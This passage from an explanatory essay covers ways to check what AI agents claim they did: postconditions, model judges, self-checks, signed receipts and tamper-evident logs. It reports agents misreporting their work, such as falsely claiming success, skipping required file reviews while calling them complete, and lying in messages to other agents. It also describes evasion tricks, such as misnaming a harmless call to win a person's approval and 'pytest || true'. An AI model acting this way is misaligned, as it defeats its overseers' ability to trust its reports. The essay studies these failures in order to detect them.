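Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a version of the read-back with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to enter an invoice in a table and create a matching record. The simulator introduced the four faults at three levels of probability. At the lowest, each fault had a probability of 2% to 5%. At the highest, the probabilities were 35% for a timeout, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict.

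One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. The other checked the postcondition first and could then retry once, using an idempotency key. Each version ran 25 times per task and fault level, for 300 runs in total.

| Task and fault level | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, immediate retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
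| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking first reduced duplicates in all six settings. The paper calls every reduction statistically significant, but in its table two of them (the customer task at low and medium fault levels) narrowly miss the usual threshold. The comparison also favors the new method, because the other agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li's results suggest that a strong model with better instructions would often check without any special software.

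A separate run on the customer task tested which part of the method helps. Immediate retries gave about 58% success and 42% duplicates, checking before a retry gave 72% and 28%, and checking with no retries by the software gave 80% and 20%. The duplicates in that last version presumably came from the model, which could call the tool again after the software reported a failure.

The published algorithm could encourage this. It returns "failure" if the outcome is still unknown after the last attempt, and a model or user who sees that is likely to try again. The software also calculates the idempotency key partly from the time, so a service may treat a later call for the same payment as a new one. And the algorithm accepts a success result without checking the ledger, so it would miss a case where the service returned "200 OK" after making only part of the change.

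Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues don't report how much the checks add to running time or cost. Each check needs at least one extra query, and a slow ledger adds further delay. They acknowledge that they tested only two tasks in a simulator, with postconditions written by hand, and that a check can't help if it reads outdated information.

### Postconditions that are too weak

Their results also contain an example of a weak postcondition. At the highest fault level, the agent that checked first succeeded in all 25 runs of the customer task, yet produced duplicates in five of them. The published postcondition for that task checks the customer's status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages, so a run that sent two would still count as a success.

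*Veritas* (2026) found similar gaps in benchmarks by running wrong solutions through the official checks. In tau2-bench, the source of Advani's customer-service data, the checks for 33 of 146 tasks accepted an agent that nearly got the task right, though they rejected one that did nothing. For another 24 tasks, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. Advani may therefore have counted some failed attempts as successes, and the totals would omit any false claims in them.

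A developer can test a postcondition the same way before relying on it. For Ortega's payment, the postcondition should reject an unchanged ledger, a payment of $57, a payment to someone with a similar name, and two payments of $75. It should also accept every correct result. If it requires the process server's full name and the bank abbreviates names, it will return "false" after a correct payment and may prompt a second payment.

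### What a query can't show

An agent can't always confirm an action by querying the external system. One social network in Li's simulator has no way to list posts, so an agent that gets a timeout there can't find out whether its post appeared. Similarly, a sent-mail folder shows that a message was sent but doesn't confirm delivery. In such cases the agent should report "submitted, not confirmed". Li's simulator lets agents list actions whose outcome they are unsure about.

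Asking a person helps only if that person has better evidence. Li's simulated operator could see what had happened, but a real user may have only the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people looked for mistakes in agents' work and missed small but important ones in the long traces that current software displays. A redesigned display made them faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An agent unsure about Ortega's payment should therefore ask her whether it appears on her bank statement, instead of asking her to approve a trace.

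Other people's changes can also mislead a checker. Suppose Ortega's brother pays the process server $75 from her account while the agent's request is stuck in a queue. The ledger now has one new payment, so the check returns "true" and the agent reports a payment it hasn't made. When its own request goes through, the process server will have received $150 in total. If the checker looks only at the balance, a refund can cause the reverse error by making the agent's payment seem never to have happened. A checker can avoid both errors by searching the ledger's full list of transactions for a unique reference included in the request. Li's scoring also counts every charge, including those that an agent later refunds.

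A read-back starts from an agent's claim, so it can't reveal an action that no agent reported. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Letting a model do the checking

Someone has to write a postcondition for each kind of action, and for some requests, such as "make this presentation clearer", simple code can't test whether the agent succeeded. Developers therefore also use model judges, like those Advani tested, or tell the agent to check its own work.

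A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it sees and what its instructions cover. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) added faults to correct runs, including four kinds that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it couldn't have detected them because it received the same text for the faulty and correct runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was still unreliable at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi also added four invented promises to replies, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 cases.

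Advani reports that judges also did little better than chance on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this result is weak evidence about their ability. All 200 runs in the test were failures, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have said no every time and scored about 0.5.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read an agent's trace with judges that could also use tools to search the web or inspect the files, databases and documents the agent had left behind. It scored the judges by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

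The gains were largest for presentation slides (31 and 25 points) and smallest for one kind of database task (2 and 6 points). Tool access didn't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini scored with them.

Model judges make errors that a fixed query would avoid. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accepted a screen because it resembled the right one, or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". They also rejected completed tasks because the change wasn't visible on the screen. *Veritas* examined a benchmark that uses one model judge for all 500 tasks. For 72 of them, the judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

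An agent can check its own work by running tests and querying the system, which is better evidence than its assurance alone. But the agent chooses what to test, so a misunderstanding that caused an error in the work can also make the test miss it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands, reconstructing each agent's first complete solution and running the official tests on it. The agents checked their work over 99% of the time but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When an agent reported an error, it was right 93% of the time.

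A pass from an agent's own check was much less reliable, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The published averages imply that about 31% of all first solutions were correct and that correct solutions were roughly 2.4 times as likely to pass as wrong ones, so a pass was still useful evidence. The agents repaired about half of the errors they found.

Agents can also misreport the check itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files.

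Rereading finished work can make it worse. *Vestrum* (2026) describes an auditor model that rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers, repairing five but breaking nine. A narrower check in the same project had specific evidence to compare with each claim. It checked each of the agent's notes against the source text as the note was written, and it repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined.

In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have an agent check its reasoning for contradictions and unsupported steps before it acts. The method improved accuracy on question-answering tests, but it doesn't query an external system. So an agent could reason without logical error from "the server returned success" to "the process server has the money" and still be wrong.

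### A robot that waits for the camera

Models that control robots can also report physical actions that didn't happen. In *GAMMA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a control system for a simulated robot arm that has to remember what it has already done. One model watches the camera images and writes short notes, such as "completed: press the first button", and another uses the notes to choose the next step. They found that the note-writing model tended to report a press when one would usually have happened, whether or not the images showed it.

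The system therefore holds back each such claim until a separate object-detection program finds evidence for it. While the button is visible in every image, the robot keeps trying to press it. When the button disappears under the gripper, the system accepts the claim and moves on. Without this rule, the success rate fell from 84% to 57% on one button task and from 36% to 13% on a harder one.

A hidden button is a fairly weak postcondition, since a gripper hovering over the button might also hide it. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026), which uses the harder of these tasks, sets a stricter one. Its instructions to the checking model state that hovering is not enough, that the images must clearly show a press of the correct button, and that "issued commands are intentions, not evidence of actions". The drawback is that the robot will press again if the camera misses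 a press, and a physical button has no idempotency key to stop the second press from counting.

### Correcting the history but not the system

When a read-back reveals that an earlier step went wrong, that step is still in the agent's history. Removing it might help, since models tend to build on mistakes in their context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), using a benchmark where agents look up values and save them in a plan. They stopped agents at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value. They then edited the history in different ways, left the wrong value in the plan, and had two other models continue the work.

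| History that the next model received | Share of the next few items it got right |
|---|---|
| The original, with the mistaken step | 50% |
| The mistaken step rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| The original, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original, plus a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value but made the results worse. One likely reason is that a model has no reason to revisit a step that its history shows as finished. But most of the loss was on items that the edit didn't mention, so this can't be the whole explanation.

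In another experiment, on 65 AppWorld tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the tool result in the history reported success or failure, and whether the change had taken effect. When the change was missing, the share of tasks completed was 28% after a false success result and 45% after an accurate failure result. When the change was present, it was 38% after a false failure result and 49% after an accurate success result. In tasks where the step added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure result, compared with 4% after an accurate success result.

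These experiments don't isolate the effect of truth. The helpful note supplied the answer as well as an accurate account, and the failure result stated that no data had changed. In the experiment with the plan, 71% of runs used up their allowed steps, so some might have recovered with more steps. Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits, not a complete system for shortening or repairing histories.

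Even so, the results support repairing the external system before cleaning up the agent's history. If Ortega's agent has paid the wrong person, its history should contain the payment and a note that the money is still in the wrong account. Both should stay there until the bank's ledger shows that the money has been returned.

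## Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

Maria Ortega can check a payment in the bank's ledger, but other checkers don't have that access. An auditor may have to decide a year later whether her agent paid the process server. Another company's agent may receive the message "Ortega approved this" and have no way to look it up. Both need a record that Ortega's agent could not have written.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

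A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash of Ortega's complaint identifies that exact text.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that the message has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true.

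A log becomes tamper-evident when each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' work, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's research on timestamping. But someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every later hash. An outside party can expose this only if it holds a checkpoint, a signed note of the log's length and overall hash at some earlier moment.

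The overall hash often comes from a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a checker knows the root of an eight-record log and wants to confirm that record 3 is in it. The checker hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4, then with the hash for records 1 and 2, and then with the hash for records 5 to 8. If the final result equals the root, record 3 is in the log.

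The three hashes the checker had to be given form an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million, a proof for a balanced log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 KB for 80 million events, which is more than the 864 bytes that 27 bare hashes would take but still small.

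### A $120 refund on order 81

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that applies these tools to messages between agents. In the paper's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Before issuing the refund, B has to check three claims A makes in support of the request: that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from api.example.com.

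1. Before each tool call, A has to ask the signer, a separate service that holds all the keys. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision in a log that A can't write to.
2. The signer asks Alice to approve a permission covering refunds of up to $200 on order 81. It records the request and her answer.
3. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs a tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
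4. A writes its message to B and attaches the records that support each claim, with their inclusion proofs and a signed checkpoint.
5. The signer adds the time and a number that it uses only once, then signs the whole message. It refuses to sign if A names another agent as the sender.
6. B checks the message with the signer's public key, without contacting A or the signer. It confirms that the message is new and addressed to B, that $120 is within the permission, and that the proofs lead to the root in the checkpoint.

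B then marks each claim proven, unproven or failed. The claim about the tests is proven if the executor ran them and they passed. It is unproven if A supplies no evidence or only its own report, and failed if the executor recorded a failure or somebody altered the record. In a demonstration, B accepted the request with Alice's approval. When A added a claim about tests but no evidence for it, B flagged the message as partly unproven. B rejected a message in which one record's hash had been changed, and another that asked for $500.

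To prove that Alice approved a call, the protocol requires three linked records: the decision about the call, the request to her, and her answer. An early draft required only her answer. Because agents name their own calls, an agent could have named a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", asked Alice to approve it, and used her answer as evidence that she had approved a refund. The protocol also refuses the command "pytest || true" as evidence, because a genuine record of it would show success whether or not the tests passed.

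### How well it caught lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained a lie. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted ten (1.4%). All ten relied on genuine but outdated evidence. In five, the agent cited a passing test run, but the tests had since failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited an earlier version of a file that it had since overwritten. The receiver accepted every lie of this kind in the test, so the 1.4% rate is low mostly because there were few of them.

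Two of the four predictions that Ghosh wrote down beforehand failed. The receiver accepted some lies, though Ghosh had predicted it would accept none. It also marked only 76 of 78 well-supported honest claims (97.4%) as proven, short of the predicted minimum of 99%. The other two were claims about fetching web pages. In both cases the agent had reached the site, but the site answered "404 not found" and the executor recorded that as an error.

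Models of six existing protocols accepted between 71% and 100% of the same lies. The comparison is rather unfair because most of those protocols were designed to confirm who sent a message or authorized a purchase, not to check whether tests passed. Ghosh also built the models from written specifications instead of running the software. The first version of Proof-Carrying Messages accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh fixed the flaws they revealed and tested again on mostly the same messages, so lies written by somebody else would be a harder test.

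A message with one claim and its evidence is typically 4.2 to 6.1 KB, about 7 to 13 times its size without the evidence. Checking it takes about a millisecond. The sender waits about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest records.

A bigger limitation for Ortega is that the protocol covers only four types of claim: tests passed, a person approved a call, the agent reached a web host, and the agent wrote a file. An agent could prove that it had reached the filing provider's server, but not that it had filed anything.

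### Other kinds of receipt

Other designs let different parties vouch for the agent. The table applies them to Ortega's complaint.

| Design | Whom the checker must trust | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the agent's own software | Whoever runs that software | The software called the filing tool and got this answer | Whether the answer was true |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | The signer and the executor | The agent reached the provider's server | Whether the provider took the complaint |
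| Receipt signed by the provider | The provider | The provider got this request and gave this answer | Whether the court accepted the complaint |
| Signed email (DKIM) | The provider's mail system | The provider's domain sent this confirmation | Whether the court accepted the complaint |
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamping service | This file existed by this time | Who wrote the file and whether it is true |
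| Notarised web session | The notary and the court's website | The court's website returned this docket page | Whether the docket has changed since |

**Receipts from the agent's own software.** *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's number, and must cite a receipt for each claim it makes. A program then checks each claim against its receipt. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has described an action that never happened. If it reports five emails and the receipt records three, it has misstated the result.

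Basu tested this on 1,800 invented responses in four languages. Two thirds contained an error he inserted, with 200 examples of each type of error. The table compares NabaOS with a method that asks the model the same question twice and flags claims that differ.

| Inserted error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by asking twice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
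| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 35% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

NabaOS also flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. These results look promising, but the figures are not fully consistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, while the six rates average 87%. With 200 examples of each type, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but none of the six is. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such rates, but the paper describes no repeated runs. Basu also acknowledges that the inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

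The signature has two weaknesses. First, according to the published formula, it covers the hash of the tool's output but not the result count or the extracted facts that the program uses for its comparisons. Someone who could edit stored receipts could change a count from three to five without invalidating the signature, although checking the count against the original output would reveal the change. Second, NabaOS signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. Anyone able to check a receipt can therefore forge one, so the receipts can help the company that runs the agent but can't convince an outsider who distrusts that company.

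Basu contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing everything that went into it. These proofs can take minutes per query. They also don't show that the output is accurate, because a model can run as designed and still hallucinate.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. The service records the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log, where the owner can find it. Ortega's agent couldn't forge such a receipt from the filing provider even if it controlled every computer it ran on. But the receipt contains only a hash of the request, so she would need the original request to compare with it before she could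 confirm which defendant and sum the request named.

A missing receipt is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have called the provider or the provider may not issue receipts. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt to help the agent's operator, and Figuera's design offers no protection if every service involved does so.

**Signed email.** DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is a simpler, widely used form of service receipt. The sending organization's mail server signs a message's text and some of its headers, and the organization publishes the public key in the domain name system. If the provider signs its confirmation emails this way, Ortega can give the original message to someone else to check. A screenshot or pasted text can't be checked this way because it doesn't carry the signature.

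A valid signature shows which domain signed the email, but not which employee or program wrote it. If the agent sends email from Ortega's account, her mail service will sign whatever the agent writes, including "I have filed the complaint." Old emails can also become hard to verify after an organization replaces its keys.

A trusted timestamping service receives the hash of a file, adds the time and signs both. It never receives the file itself, so it will timestamp an invented court receipt just as it would a real one. Timestamps are more useful for detecting later changes to a log. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, an outside service timestamps checkpoints that each cover a batch of records. If an operator rewrote Monday's records on Friday, they would no longer match Monday's checkpoint.

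**Notarised web sessions.** A saved copy of a docket page doesn't prove what the court's website returned. In an ordinary secure connection, the browser and the website share the keys that authenticate the data, so a user with those keys can fabricate a page that passes the same checks. *DECO* (2019) solves this without any change to the website, by splitting the keys between the user and a verifier until the user has committed to a record of the session.

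TLSNotary, a similar protocol, can let a notary do the verifier's part of the work. According to *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024), the notary can sign the session data without seeing its contents. The user can later reveal only selected parts. Ortega's agent could keep her password hidden while showing that the court's website returned her case. If the agent's operator also runs the notary, the operator could fabricate the session.

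In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) measured how much a notary slows agents that call language models over the web. A request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarized request took 6.6 seconds, because each request resends the growing history. They say notarized calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones, but at the 32nd message this was true of only one of the five models they tested. A single docket search should be closer to the first-message figure. However, the public notary they used limited downloads to 16 KB per session, and many web pages are larger.

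A proxy running on protected hardware was much faster, adding at most 18% overhead. But it handles the unencrypted data, so its users have to trust the hardware to keep their passwords secret.

### Does a receipt prove that the action worked?

The main objection to all these designs is that a signature shows where a record came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that the recorded effect occurred or lasted. If a tool returns success but changes nothing, an honest executor will report success, the signer will log it, and the signatures and inclusion proofs will all be valid. An effect may also not last, and the ten lies that Ghosh's receiver accepted show how a true record can then support a false impression of the present.

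How much a receipt proves depends on who issues it. A receipt from the agent's software or the filing provider can't confirm the court's decision, but a federal court's Notice of Electronic Filing normally confirms the filing itself. A signed entry from the bank's own ledger is similarly strong evidence of a payment. Receipts from the system of record come closest to proving that an action took effect, though a court can later strike a filing and a bank can reverse a payment.

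A read-back shows the current state, and a receipt can help show who caused it. If Ortega's brother had filed the complaint on paper, the docket would still list it, but the provider would have no receipt for a request from her agent. She therefore has good reason to both keep the receipt and check the docket.

Ghosh suggests that checkers who can't query the system refuse evidence older than a set limit. The limit should apply to the oldest record, because a sender can add newer ones. A receiver who has the file can also hash it and compare the result with the claim to rule out a later change. A planned version of the protocol would include every record from the claimed action up to the time of sending, which would add about 1 KB per record. The receiver could then see a later test failure in the same session, but not a change that somebody made elsewhere.

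Some effects are never recorded in any computer system. The bank's receipt shows that the process server received $75, but evidence that he handed the papers to Harbor Property Management has to come from him or from someone who saw him do it.

### Actions missing from the log

A log can be free of tampering and still leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's March log is signed and its hashes are all correct, but it lists only three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four.

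The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore calls that email undecidable rather than a violation. For another email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals logged no approval. If that server's log is complete, this email alone refutes the firm's claim.

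Proving that a person approved every email in March is much harder. If the agent sent an unapproved email and never logged it, the signed log would be identical to one from a month in which it sent no such email. Someone who sees only the log therefore can't safely conclude that every email was approved, and more signatures on the same log don't help. The firm needs a record from another source that would have captured every email, such as the gateway's.

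Designers of these systems describe this limit differently. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system protects recorded events but doesn't guarantee that every event is recorded. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. By Zhao's argument, that can be true of the records in the log, but it can be true of everything the agent did only if every action must pass through the logging software.

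Current agent software seldom provides a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in every one only the framework wrote the record. People and models who read such records could often identify what had gone wrong in a run, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. A hash chain protects an entry only after the agent's software has written it. Zhao reports a test from the same project in which a hash chain kept by that software flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them.

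### Keys, privacy and adoption

All of these designs fail if the wrong party gets the signing key. An agent that can read files on its own computer might find a key stored there, so the signer should run somewhere the agent can't reach. In Proof-Carrying Messages, a single key signs the messages, the permissions and the log's checkpoints, so anyone who steals it could forge all three. Independent witnesses can cosign checkpoints and expose a log that shows different histories to different people, but they don't cosign messages or permissions. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and permissions as work for a later version.

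A thief could also backdate a receipt to before the theft. Figuera therefore relies on the time the public log added the receipt, which the thief doesn't control. An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read old receipts.

A full record of an agent's work may contain Ortega's address, her payments and the details of her dispute. Replacing this information with hashes doesn't necessarily hide it. Someone who knew everything in a record except the amount could hash every sum from $1 to $10,000 and see which one matched. Ghosh's signer prevents this by mixing a random 32-byte value, called a salt, into each hash of a call's details. The agent reveals the salt only for the calls it is proving. Any record the agent sends still shows the receiver the approver's name, the tools and the times, and the agent can't take that information back.

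Adoption may be the hardest problem for the strongest receipts, because courts, banks and other services have to issue them, and Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to do so today. Proof-Carrying Messages and notarised web sessions don't require the service to change, but somebody still has to run a signer or a notary that the checker trusts.

Regulation may produce more logs without making them more independent. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require some high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao points out that the rule doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could apparently comply with a log that only its own agent software writes.
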